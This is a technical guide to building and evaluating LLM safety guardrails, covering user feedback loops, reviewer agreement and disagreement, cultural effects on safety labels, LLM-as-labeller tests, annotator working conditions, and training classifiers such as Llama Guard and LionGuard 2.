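Users can report violations that a guardrail missed, but their reports are a poor measure of how common those violations are. At Pinterest, the measured share of views that went to violating posts correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues explain that people under-report many harms, some users don't report content they were looking for, and rare categories produce too few reports to track. The same problems probably affect chatbots. A user who asks for weapon instructions and gets them has no reason to complain, and an asylum seeker given the wrong appeal deadline may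 not know it is wrong.

Many complaints appear in the conversation itself, as when a user tells a chatbot that it has made a mistake. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) extracted such messages from public chat collections and asked Gemini 3 Flash whether each complaint would apply to anyone who asked the same question. It classified 47.9% of them as applying to anyone. The others reflected personal needs, such as a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A human annotator checked 165 of these classifications and found 86% correct.

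Complaints can reveal errors that an LLM judge would miss. In another test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers and had models revise them with and without a simulated complaint. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the error, a judge model preferred the corrected answer 81% of the time when a small model had written both revisions, but only 55% when a larger model had. The study was about answer quality, not guardrails, but it gives teams a good reason to have people check complaints instead of letting an LLM dismiss them.

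Appeals reveal false positives, which are acceptable messages or answers that the guardrail blocked. Only users who know about a block and care enough to challenge it will appeal, and many people will just reword their question. Users also can't tell whether an output filter was right to block an answer they never saw. The share of appeals that succeed is therefore a bad estimate of the false positive rate. Reviewers should label complaints and appeals under the same policy as everything else, but the team should record where each item came from and leave these items out of estimates based on random samples.

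### Feeding errors back into the guardrail

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber uses for its customer-facing AI agents. An LLM compares each message with written lists of what the agent should and shouldn't handle. To find errors in production, a stronger model judges messages without seeing the guardrail's decisions. People then review the cases where the two models disagree and a sample of those where they agree. The sample of agreements matters because both models may make the same mistake. If people review every disagreement but only one agreement in 100, each reviewed agreement should count 100 times.

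Another model groups the errors and drafts changes to the lists, but it can't deploy them. The new version must first pass tests on held-out examples and then a human review. After that, it runs on live traffic without blocking anything, then with blocking on for a limited share of traffic.

Pal and colleagues measured the effect of revising the lists on a benchmark of 2,180 mostly synthetic messages. After one revision, accuracy rose from 92.4% to 96.0%, and the share of bad messages that got through fell from 11.0% to 4.8%. They tested each version on a different half of the benchmark, so part of the gain may come from one half being easier. In a similar test with three parts, a second revision let fewer bad messages through but wrongly blocked 3.9% of acceptable ones, up from 2.7%. The paper reports that in live use the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of acceptable messages and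 wrongly allows fewer than 2% of bad ones. It does not compare these rates with and without the feedback process, so how much that process contributes is unknown.

The first Aegis paper proposes using feedback to choose between several classifiers instead of revising one. Every classifier starts with the same weight, and the system picks one at random in proportion to the weights. When a reviewer disagrees with a classifier's decision, the system lowers that classifier's weight, by about 5% per error at one of the settings tested. Short periods of review alternate with much longer ones in which the best classifier runs without feedback. The system learned to favour the better classifiers, but the tests used GPT-4 in place of human reviewers and a public dataset in place of live traffic.

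The evidence is weakest for SafeGPT, a design for stopping employees from sharing confidential data with LLMs. In *SafeGPT*, Desai, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose prioritizing feedback on uncertain cases and retraining periodically. The system would adjust its thresholds in response to reported false positives and add missed leaks to the list of things to detect. The paper states that feedback cuts false positives by 34% a month, but its main experiments compare filters on synthetic data and never run the feedback process over time. It also reports an overall false positive rate below 12%, although the rate was 78.6% on its test set of business scenarios. Desai, Tang and colleagues leave deployment in a real company to future work.

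A team can test its own feedback process more directly by keeping the old version of the guardrail and running it alongside the new one on the same random sample of new outputs. People then label that sample without seeing either version's verdicts.

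## Getting dependable labels and handling disagreement

Even careful reviewers often label the same answer differently. They may disagree because of a mistake, a gap in the policy or a real difference of opinion about what counts as harm. A team needs to know which it is before it uses the labels to build a guardrail.

### Setting up the labelling task

Who should review depends largely on the policy. Crowd workers, recruited online for short tasks, can label plain insults cheaply, but a rule about asylum deadlines needs a lawyer, and a rule about tone in Kurdish needs a native speaker. Few people are both, so the team may have to split the work, with the native speaker judging the tone and translating the asylum advice for the lawyer to check. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) recommend experts wherever possible, and highly trained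 crowd workers at the least.

Using more reviewers per item means labeling fewer items. For example, 3,000 labels can cover 3,000 items once or 1,000 items three times. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right 97% of the time. Voting doesn't help if all three misread the same rule. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) note in *Whose View of Safety?* that safety evaluations often stop at three to five ratings per item. A sensible plan for a small team is to label most training items once, give a random portion to a second reviewer to measure agreement, and put three reviewers on every held-out item, because an error there distorts every later test.

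Reviewers also need the right context. "Yes, two tablets is fine" could be good or dangerous advice, depending on the user's previous message. If reviewers see the whole conversation but the guardrail receives only the last reply, the guardrail cannot reliably reproduce their labels. The team then has to give the guardrail more of the conversation or accept some errors.

The form should have separate safety labels for the prompt and the response. If a user asks how to build a bomb and the bot refuses, the prompt is unsafe and the response is safe. Many publicly available safety datasets have only one label for the pair, and a filter trained on them could block refusals. An "unsure" option is also useful because it lets reviewers avoid guessing about a cultural reference they don't recognise.

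*Human + AI* (Rajgarhia, Mukherji and colleagues, 2025) describes a common setup where two people do each task and a third arbitrates if they disagree too much. The team should keep the original labels as well as the arbitrator's decision, because it can't measure agreement from the decision alone.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers label the same 200 answers.

| | B: unsafe | B: safe | Total |
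|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsafe | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| A: safe | 15 | 150 | 165 |
| Total | 35 | 165 | 200 |

They agree on 170 answers, or 85%. But most answers are safe, so two people who each marked a random 17.5% of answers unsafe would also agree often. Both would say "unsafe" 0.175 × 0.175 = 3.1% of the time and "safe" 0.825 × 0.825 = 68.1% of the time, so they would agree on 71.1% of answers by chance.

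Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement here is (0.85 − 0.711) ÷ (1 − 0.711), or about 0.48, which is a little less than half the distance between chance and perfect agreement. The raw counts are also worrying, because the reviewers agreed on only 20 of the 50 answers that at least one of them marked unsafe.

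Kappa depends on how common violations are. If the reviewers had agreed on 85 unsafe and 85 safe answers, with the same 30 disagreements, agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be 0.70. Kappa can therefore be higher on a sample that a filter has enriched with violations than on a random sample, even if the reviewers are no better.

Cohen's kappa works for two reviewers who label the same items. For larger groups, missing labels or graded scales, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.44 for ratings of politeness, 0.27 for toxicity and 0.24 for the safety of chatbot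 conversations. The safety ratings come from DICES-350, a public dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations.

An alpha of 0.24 would be alarming for a task like counting words, but it is harder to interpret for safety judgments because agreement statistics don't show why reviewers disagreed. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since reviewers can make the same mistake.

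### Mistakes, unclear policies and differing values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, separates three causes of disagreement. The examples below are illustrative.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A reviewer labels the user's abusive question instead of the bot's polite reply | Clearer instructions, training and quality checks |
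| Unclear policy | The policy requires the bot to reject false claims but doesn't say whether changing the subject is enough | A more precise rule, then relabelling of the affected items |
| Differing values | Two reviewers understand the ban on offensive jokes but disagree about a joke on religion | A deliberate decision about whose judgement applies |

The wrong remedy for disagreement can do harm. Retraining reviewers who disagree because of their values may only teach them to hide their opinions, and treating misreadings as differences in views builds errors into the guardrail.

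To find the cause of a disagreement, Oesterling and colleagues propose the Annotator Policy Model, which infers each reviewer's unwritten rules from the labels alone. They argue that asking reviewers for their reasons adds a lot of work, and that people often can't report accurately how they made a decision.

The method starts with a list of concepts that might make a text unsafe, such as ammunition. For the first tests, GPT-4o extracted candidate phrases from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and the researchers merged these into 483 concepts. Software then marks which concepts are present in each text, but not whether they are harmful. A simple model learns which concepts, or combinations of concepts, predict that a given reviewer will label a text unsafe. The model treats a text as safe unless it finds evidence of harm. Because every reviewer's model uses the same concepts, researchers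 can directly compare the rules the models learn.

In a controlled test, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The models recovered the difference from the labels, though this was an easy case because the policies differed by a whole topic.

Oesterling and colleagues report accuracy above 80% in their abstract, but their detailed results range from 71% to 91%. The highest figures are for BeaverTails' own labels. For the five LLMs used as annotators, accuracy was between 71% and 83%, and the rule-based version found only 47% to 78% of the items the LLMs had marked unsafe. The learned rules are therefore useful for deciding what to investigate, but they leave out much of what an annotator does.

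The paper also reports that pairs of LLMs gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of BeaverTails items about drugs and weapons. The researchers expect people to disagree more, but they did not measure this on the same items.

The most useful results come from real people's labels in DICES-350. The researchers built a model for each of the 123 raters and compared it with a model of the safety experts' labels. They found three recurring differences:

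- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved badly, even when the chatbot had responded safely. The instructions asked about the chatbot's response, so this was a mistake.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts accepted this, but the policy was unclear.
- Some objected to follow-up questions that invited the user to continue with a harmful topic. The policy was unclear here too.

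A team could fix the first problem with a separate prompt label and the others with a sentence or two in the policy. But Oesterling and colleagues did not test whether having people label again after such changes would improve agreement.

They also concede that unclear wording and differing values often overlap. For example, a rule that accepts changes of subject makes the policy clearer, but it also favors the view of reviewers who find them acceptable. The models can show what people disagree about, but they can't explain why. For a small team, it is probably enough for two reviewers to discuss 30 of their disputed items and sort them by cause. Their explanations may be imperfect, but a misread instruction should be easy to spot.

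### How culture and demography affect labels

Reviewers' backgrounds affect their labels, though usually less than individual differences do. Rastogi and colleagues studied this with DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Each pair was rated by 20 to 30 or more people.

Overall agreement was 0.24. When raters scored how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a white rater was 0.57. Both gaps were smaller when raters judged how harmful *other people* would find the image.

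Small average differences can still change the verdict on individual items. Simulations with five ratings at a time covered 450 pairs about bias, and the South Asian, Latinx and Black rater groups each flagged 24 to 28 that everyone else would probably have passed. Two automated classifiers and raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the bias problems that the diverse pool identified. The study did not record the trained raters' demographics, so their training, their backgrounds or both could explain what they missed.

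DIVE probably overstates how much people disagree about ordinary content, because its creators chose prompts that people had written to provoke unsafe images and favoured prompt-image pairs on which earlier raters had split. It also covers only images, so its results may not hold for text.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) started from 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets that included both the raters' demographics and where they came from. In six of the eight, a rater's cultural zone, such as Latin America or Orthodox Europe, helped predict their safety ratings after accounting for demographics. DIVE was one of the exceptions, perhaps because all its raters lived in the UK or the US.

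Accounting for culture had a small effect, reducing the unexplained variation between raters by an average of 4.6%. Most of the variation was between people from the same cultural zone, so it would be a mistake to treat one Brazilian reviewer as representative of Latin America.

The study also estimated how many items a less diverse pool would get wrong. It sorted countries into four groups by their scores on two scales from an international values survey, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression. It then counted items that only one group would probably call unsafe. For example, all five raters from one group said a comment attacking the Catholic Church was offensive, while none of the eight from another did. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met this definition. A stricter cut-off reduced the share to about 3%.

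The 10% figure may include items that were flagged by chance. Suppose three people from each of the four groups rate an item. If two people from one group vote "unsafe" and nobody else does, the study's formula would count the item as culturally sensitive, with a probability of 57%. Two votes out of twelve could easily be chance. The stricter cut-off would exclude this item, so 3% seems a safer figure for planning, and that would still be 30 items in a set of 1,000.

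### Majority votes, soft labels and group labels

Suppose ten people review an answer that tells an Iranian refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. Seven say it is safe. The three who say it is unsafe are the only ones who have worked with asylum seekers. The team can record this result in several ways.

| Method | Label for this answer | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe | Removes scattered mistakes and gives a clear verdict | Discards the minority's view |
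| Soft label | 30% unsafe | Keeps the amount of disagreement | Doesn't show who disagreed or why |
| Separate group labels | Unsafe for asylum workers, safe for the others | Shows a pattern between groups | Needs many reviewers and a choice between groups |

Majority voting suits rules that reviewers interpret the same way, such as a ban on giving out card numbers. It is risky when a few reviewers know something the others don't. Here the three asylum workers are right about the danger, so the team should treat the case as a question of expertise and follow their label. On questions of value, the result depends on which reviewers the team recruited. In DICES-350, Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had identifiable rules for conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

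A soft label distinguishes a 7–3 split from a unanimous verdict, which helps a team find borderline items. But a label of 30% unsafe could mean that three of ten reviewers were careless, that the rule was unclear, or that only three recognised a serious harm. Soft labels are also unreliable with few reviewers. If 30% of all possible reviewers would call an answer unsafe, about a third of randomly chosen three-person panels will contain no one who would call it unsafe, and about a fifth will contain a majority who would.

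Group labels make the most sense when a guardrail will serve a particular community, or when one group bears most of the harm. They quickly become expensive, since three reviewers from each of DIVE's 30 groups would mean 90 labels per item. The team still has to decide what the guardrail should do when groups disagree. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that the system flags anything any group considers harmful. The extra rules can only add flags, so this would reduce missed harms but also block more answers that most users find acceptable.

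Evidence that group information improves predictions is mixed. Xu and colleagues built a model that predicts each person's rating from the text and the person's demographics. It beat the alternatives for every demographic group on a large toxicity dataset. On DICES-350, where demographics had little influence on ratings, a fine-tuned Llama model outperformed it. A team doing safety work should therefore check that the groups' ratings differ before paying for group labels.

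Whichever method a team uses, it should store every individual label with an anonymous reviewer ID and any relevant expertise, so that it can switch methods later.

### When an LLM can label instead of people

An LLM can label thousands of items for the price of a few expert hours. Teams usually check these labels against a human majority vote, but a score of 80% means little unless they know how well a person would do on the same test. Calderon and colleagues designed the Alternative Annotator Test, or Alt-Test, to compare the LLM with human annotators in this way. LionGuard 2 used it for its Singapore classifier.

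The test works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same random sample. Calderon and colleagues suggest 50 to 100 items. The LLM labels them too.
2. The team leaves out one reviewer. For each item, it checks whether the LLM or that reviewer agrees more closely with the remaining people. A tie counts as a success for both.
3. The team calculates how often each of them did at least as well as the other. It also sets an allowance, called epsilon, for the LLM's lower cost. The suggested values are 0.2 when the reviewers are experts, 0.15 for skilled reviewers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
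4. A paired t-test checks whether the LLM's success rate is significantly higher than the reviewer's rate minus epsilon.
5. The team repeats steps 2 to 4 for every reviewer and corrects the results for the number of tests.
6. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the reviewers.

Suppose that, on 100 items, the LLM agrees better with the other reviewers on 8, the left-out reviewer does on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the LLM's success rate is 88% and the reviewer's is 92%. The LLM wins with an epsilon of 0.15 (p is about 0.008) but not with 0.1 (p is about 0.09). It was slightly worse in both cases, so the result depends on how much accuracy the team will give up for a cheaper label. The suggested values are most lenient when the LLM replaces experts, because experts cost the most. That is questionable for a safety policy, where experts' mistakes and omissions may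 matter most. Calderon and colleagues say that the consequences of errors should also influence the choice of epsilon. A team should set it before seeing the results.

Rare violations cause a bigger problem. If only 5 of 100 sampled answers are unsafe, an LLM that labels everything "safe" will tie with the reviewers on nearly every item and pass easily. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and propose giving more weight to items with rare labels. A team building a guardrail should use this weighting, include plenty of violations in the sample, and check the LLM's recall on them separately.

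The original test also needs the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*, which repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. They tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets, using each LLM only on the types of data it could handle. The LLMs passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of LLM and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each used its best prompting method. Results varied greatly by task, from every LLM passing on one set of restaurant reviews to none passing on a set about persuasion.

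On DICES-350, four LLMs passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 demographic groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models failed in the Latinx group. Human agreement on this dataset was only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test, because an LLM has little to match when people barely agree.

Telling an LLM to answer as a member of a group is not a dependable substitute for recruiting people from that group. Saakyan and colleagues found that neither prompted nor fine-tuned models could reliably predict the judgements of their four cultural groups. Fine-tuned models were somewhat better at finding items the groups might disagree on. The better one had an F1 of 0.72 on a balanced test, although labelling every item "sensitive" would have scored 0.67. A team might use such a model to decide which items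 need a wider range of reviewers, but not to label those items.

A pass also applies only to the task and policy tested. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately, and a team should also test each language and each major policy revision separately. Neither version of the test can detect errors that the LLM and the human reviewers share.

### Using AI to help reviewers

A team can also keep people in charge and use AI to speed up their work. Rajgarhia and colleagues at the data annotation company Centific tested this in 13 locales, including Hindi in India and Vietnamese in Vietnam. Annotators wrote prompts containing invented personal data, such as passport numbers, to train guardrails that detect such data. The software suggested realistic details, used GPT-4o to check whether each prompt followed the instructions, and warned annotators when they repeated themselves.

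The researchers gave 100 tasks per locale to a group with these tools and 100 similar tasks to a group without them. The average time to write and review a prompt was about 43% lower with the tools, and the reduction ranged from 15% to 70% by locale. However, they did not separate the effects of the different tools or test whether the data produced a more accurate guardrail. Much of the work also differed from labelling. A tool that supplies a fake passport number saves an annotator from looking up the format, but it wouldn't help a reviewer judge whether medical advice is dangerous.

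The closest equivalent for labelling is to show reviewers a suggested label that they can accept or change. They may accept wrong suggestions, especially when they are tired or have a quota to meet. Agreement statistics may not reveal the problem, because kappa goes up when two reviewers accept the same suggestion, whether or not it is right.

A team can measure this influence by hiding the suggestions on a random half of the items. If reviewers mark 4% of answers unsafe when the software suggests "safe" and 9% of similar answers unsafe when they see no suggestion, the suggestions are probably swaying them. The team can also include a few suggestions it knows are wrong and count how many of them reviewers correct. Reviewers should label the held-out set without suggestions, because otherwise the test will partly measure how well the guardrail matches the software that made the suggestions.

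### Reviewers' working conditions

Safety labelling can require people to read disturbing material for hours. In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech for a filter that OpenAI was building. The workers, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. All four workers TIME interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred.

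The workers told TIME that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama disputed this and put the number at 70. At 250 passages, a worker would have had just over two minutes for each one, and some passages were more than 1,000 words long. Apart from the harm to the workers, nobody can apply a detailed policy carefully at that speed.

In April 2025, content moderators' unions from several countries launched a global alliance in Nairobi to campaign on low pay, insecure work and trauma. Content moderation overlaps with data labelling, and some outsourcing companies do both.

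DIVE shows that better conditions are possible, at least in a short research study. Rastogi and colleagues paid each rater $22.50, or about $36 an hour, for a session that averaged 37 minutes and covered roughly 50 prompt-image pairs. Raters saw only the prompt at first and could then view the image or skip it. The researchers also encouraged breaks and gave raters links to mental health resources. Contractors who label harmful content every day face far more exposure, and a list of links would not be enough support for them.

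Saakyan and colleagues warned in 2026 that crowd workers with more than one nationality may report whichever one earns the highest wages, so they prefer to use workers' country of birth or the country where they have lived longest as a guide to cultural background. They also note that collecting more personal details makes reviewers easier to identify, which is a serious concern for someone labelling political or sexual content.

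A team that hires a contractor can put conditions in the contract, such as hourly pay instead of pay per item, a daily limit on graphic material, paid counselling, and the right to skip an item without a penalty. The team should record skipped items and send them to someone else. Otherwise, the most disturbing content will be missing from the labelled data.

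## Training a classifier on reviewers' labels

Once reviewers have labelled enough items, engineers can train a classifier to predict the label of a new one. In one common design, they fine-tune a language model, continuing its training on the labelled items until it outputs the right label. In another, they leave an existing model unchanged, use it to turn each text into a list of numbers, and train a much smaller network on those numbers. The small network takes far less computation to train, and in a test by Singapore's government it came close to the accuracy of a fine-tuned model.

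### Fine-tuning a language model

Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for later guard models. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, started with Llama 2 7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. They took opening messages from Anthropic's public harmlessness data and had another Llama model answer them, sometimes helpfully and sometimes with a refusal. Meta's in-house red team then labelled 13,997 prompt-response pairs, marking each prompt and each response as safe or unsafe and assigning it a category. The researchers used three quarters of the pairs for training and the rest for testing.

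The training works as follows:

1. Engineers put each conversation into a template. The template specifies whether to judge the user or the assistant, lists numbered harm categories with descriptions, and sets the format of the verdict.
2. They attach the reviewer's label as the correct output. This is the word "safe", or the word "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories.
3. The model gives a probability to each possible next word. If the right word is "unsafe" and the model gives it 0.30, the loss is −ln 0.30, or 1.20. At 0.80 the loss would be only 0.22. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss across all the examples.
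4. In use, the probability that the first word is "unsafe" serves as the guardrail's score.

In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer violates the rule on criminal planning. The same model can judge both because the template specifies whether to assess the question or the answer.

The template also made each label more useful for training. Inan and colleagues removed the violated categories from some templates and changed the correct output to "safe", so that the model would learn to judge only by the categories listed.

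On Meta's own test set, the area under Llama Guard's precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages labelled under a different policy, it was 0.626. Further training on ToxicChat improved Llama Guard's performance, and with a fifth of the training data it did about as well as plain Llama 2 did with all of it. A team with few labels may therefore do better to start from an existing guard model, even one trained under another policy. Llama Guard's training data was entirely in English, and some categories had few examples. Only 89 prompts concerned self-harm, which leaves about 22 for testing.

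For NVIDIA's Aegis, Ghosh and colleagues continued training Llama Guard on 11,000 items. Their dataset had by then grown to 26,541 items and 86,736 human annotations, at least three per item. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds two thin matrices beside a large weight matrix and trains only those two. Their setting would add 131,072 trainable numbers for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, less than 1% of its original 16.8 million weights.

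Aegis reviewers could mark ambiguous items "Needs Caution". Ghosh and colleagues trained one version of the model with these items labeled unsafe and another with them labeled safe.

| Model | AUPRC on the Aegis test set | F1 on the Aegis test set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama Guard | 0.930 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| "Needs Caution" counted as unsafe | 0.941 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| "Needs Caution" counted as safe | 0.941 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

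F1, which depends on the model's decision threshold, changed a lot, while AUPRC, which measures how well a model ranks items across all thresholds, hardly changed. Much of the gain on the Aegis test set may therefore have come from a better threshold, which a team can sometimes find without any training. The choice of how to treat ambiguous items also moved F1 by nine points, although the reviewers' labels stayed the same.

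People supplied a much smaller share of the labels for WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) describe training it on 86,759 items, about 87% of them synthetic. GPT-4 labelled the responses that other models had written. The researchers checked these labels against the majority vote of human annotators on a sample of 500 items. The two agreed on 92% of labels for harmful prompts and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for harmful responses. Not all of the roughly 90 disagreements about harmful responses were GPT-4's mistakes, since people labelling the test set also agreed only moderately on that category (kappa 0.50). Three annotators labelled each test item, and the researchers kept the majority label.

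WildGuard also predicts whether a response is a refusal. If a user asks how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, an explanation and a refusal are both harmless, so both get the same harm label. A team that wants to count needless refusals therefore has to label refusals separately.

Large guard models are slow partly because they write their verdicts word by word. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a 0.3-billion-parameter model that reads the text and all the labels together, then scores every label in one pass. Its average F1 on harmful prompts was 87.7 out of 100, compared with 89.4 for the best of the larger models tested. It took 26 milliseconds on short inputs, while an 8-billion-parameter guard model took 426. *UniGuard* (2026) describes another compromise, which keeps the large guard model but replaces the written verdict with a simple classifier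 that reads the model's final internal values.

### Training a small network on frozen embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model produces 3,072 numbers for each text. Engineers run every labelled text through an embedding model once, store the embeddings, and train a small network to predict the labels from them. They call the embeddings "frozen" because the model that makes them never changes. If the policy changes, the team relabels the affected texts and retrains the network on the stored embeddings.

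The network can use only the information that the embedding preserves. An answer that tells a refugee to contact their embassy and one that warns them to stay away from it share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings may be very close. Fine-tuning can change how the language model itself represents the two answers. Before choosing a design, a team should test it on similar pairs of answers drawn from its own policy.

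Labels with several levels may also be harder for the small network. *Argo* (2026), a study of sorting company emails, found that an embedding classifier worked well for labels with two values, but F1 dropped by over 15% for labels with more values. *Argo* attributes the drop to the variety of the emails and the uneven distribution of the labels.

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, chose the embedding design for both versions of its LionGuard classifier. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) describes the first version, built for Singlish, a creole that mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. LLMs labelled 138,000 forum comments, while the team labelled only 200 difficult ones by hand. Those 200 were enough to show that Llama 2 labelled almost everything unsafe, and the team dropped it as a labeller. Half the comments came from threads that discussed controversial topics or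 contained offensive words, but only about 6% of the whole set was labelled unsafe.

### Building LionGuard 2

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, which Singapore's government uses in its own services. The team compared six LLMs with six human reviewers on the Alt-Test and chose the three that matched the reviewers best: Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These three labelled every text, and the team kept only the texts on which all three agreed, because this worked better than a majority vote.

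The team also removed near-duplicates and many of the safe texts. This left 26,207 training texts, of which 20,333 were local forum comments, 2,098 were comments that an LLM had rewritten as chatbot requests, and 3,776 came from public English datasets. About 13% were unsafe.

Keeping only texts with unanimous labels removed about 28% of the texts when Foo and Khoo trained their binary classifier. The discarded texts probably include many of the hardest cases, which will still appear in live traffic.

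The network passes each embedding through two shared layers and then through seven "heads", small output layers that each make one prediction. One head predicts safe or unsafe. The other six cover hateful content, sexual content, self-harm, insults, violence and other misconduct. The network has 850,000 parameters and takes up 3.2 megabytes.

Four of the categories have two levels of severity. For hateful content, Level 1 is a discriminatory remark and Level 2 is hate speech. Anything that reaches Level 2 has also reached Level 1, so the head produces two linked probabilities:

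p₁ = P(Level 1 or higher)

p₂ = P(Level 2)

0 ≤ p₂ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1

The head starts with two raw numbers, z₁ and z₂, and converts each to a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose a comment gets 1.4 and −0.85. Then p₁ is 0.80 and p₂ is 0.30, which gives:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | 1 − p₁ | 0.20 |
| Exactly Level 1 | p₁ − p₂ | 0.50 |
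| Level 2 | p₂ | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for each level, the guardrail would flag the comment at Level 1 but not at Level 2.

If the two raw numbers were swapped, the probability of "exactly Level 1" would be −0.50, which is impossible. Two separate sigmoids do not prevent this, so anyone copying the design has to keep the second number from exceeding the first. One way is to have the second output predict the share of cases at Level 1 or above that reach Level 2. In the example that share would be 0.375, and multiplying it by 0.80 gives the original 0.30.

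During training, a safe text has the targets (0, 0), a Level 1 text has (1, 0), and a Level 2 text has (1, 1). If the labellers put the example comment at Level 1, the loss is −ln 0.80 − ln 0.70, or 0.58. If they put it at Level 2, the loss is −ln 0.80 − ln 0.30, or 1.43, and training raises p₂.

It is hard to tell how well the severity heads work. On RabakBench, a public test set of Singaporean text, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 77.2 for Level 1 sexual content but only 48.8 for Level 2. The published results include Level 2 hate and self-harm scores for several competitors but not for LionGuard 2. A team that wants to block Level 2 and flag Level 1 would need to test both levels on its own labels.

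### Comparing designs and sources of data

Before settling on frozen embeddings, Tan and colleagues ran a pilot on 31,000 Singlish sentences. They compared the small network with Llama Guard 3, which they fine-tuned with LoRA, and Arctic, an open embedding model that they also fine-tuned.

| Design | F1, team's test set | F1, RabakBench Singlish | Training hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen OpenAI embeddings plus six heads | 82.9 | 85.8 | CPU, 60 seconds |
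| Fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B | 82.1 | 89.8 | A100 graphics processor, 16 hours |
| Fine-tuned Arctic plus six heads | 74.1 | 67.3 | T4 graphics processor, 3 hours |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the small network performs about as well as the fine-tuned models with much less computing. That is fair for their own test set, but Llama Guard scored four points higher on RabakBench. If precision and recall were equal, the small network would miss about 14 of every 100 violations there and Llama Guard about 10. A service where missed violations are dangerous might well find that difference worth 16 hours of computing.

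The 60 seconds probably covers only training the network, not computing the embeddings. LionGuard 2 embeds about 250 tokens (words or parts of words) per second when it handles one text at a time. At that speed, 31,000 sentences of 20 tokens each would take about 41 minutes, although batching would shorten this. The team only has to embed each text once, so retraining would still be quick.

The embedding model mattered a great deal. With OpenAI's embeddings, the final classifier had an F1 of 88.1 on RabakBench's Singlish texts, while the next-best model reached 64.2. A small Qwen model did better than OpenAI's on the team's own test set, at 87.2 against 77.0, but scored only 61.4 on the Singlish texts. Three of the Qwen model's other scores are identical to those of a Cohere model, so the published figures may contain a copying error. Tan and colleagues advise other teams to repeat the comparison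 on their own data.

They also trained the same network on different sources of data:

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Local comments only | 80.3 |
| Public English datasets only | 45.3 |
| Both | 81.5 |

Nearly all of the classifier's performance came from the local comments. Some of the 35-point gap may come from quantity, since the final training set had more than five times as many local comments as English texts. But adding English data sometimes hurt performance. The team dropped three public datasets for this reason, including Aegis 2.0, and some of the excluded data lowered F1 by as much as 30%. An LLM had already relabelled those texts, so conflicting labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The texts were probably too different from what Singaporeans write.

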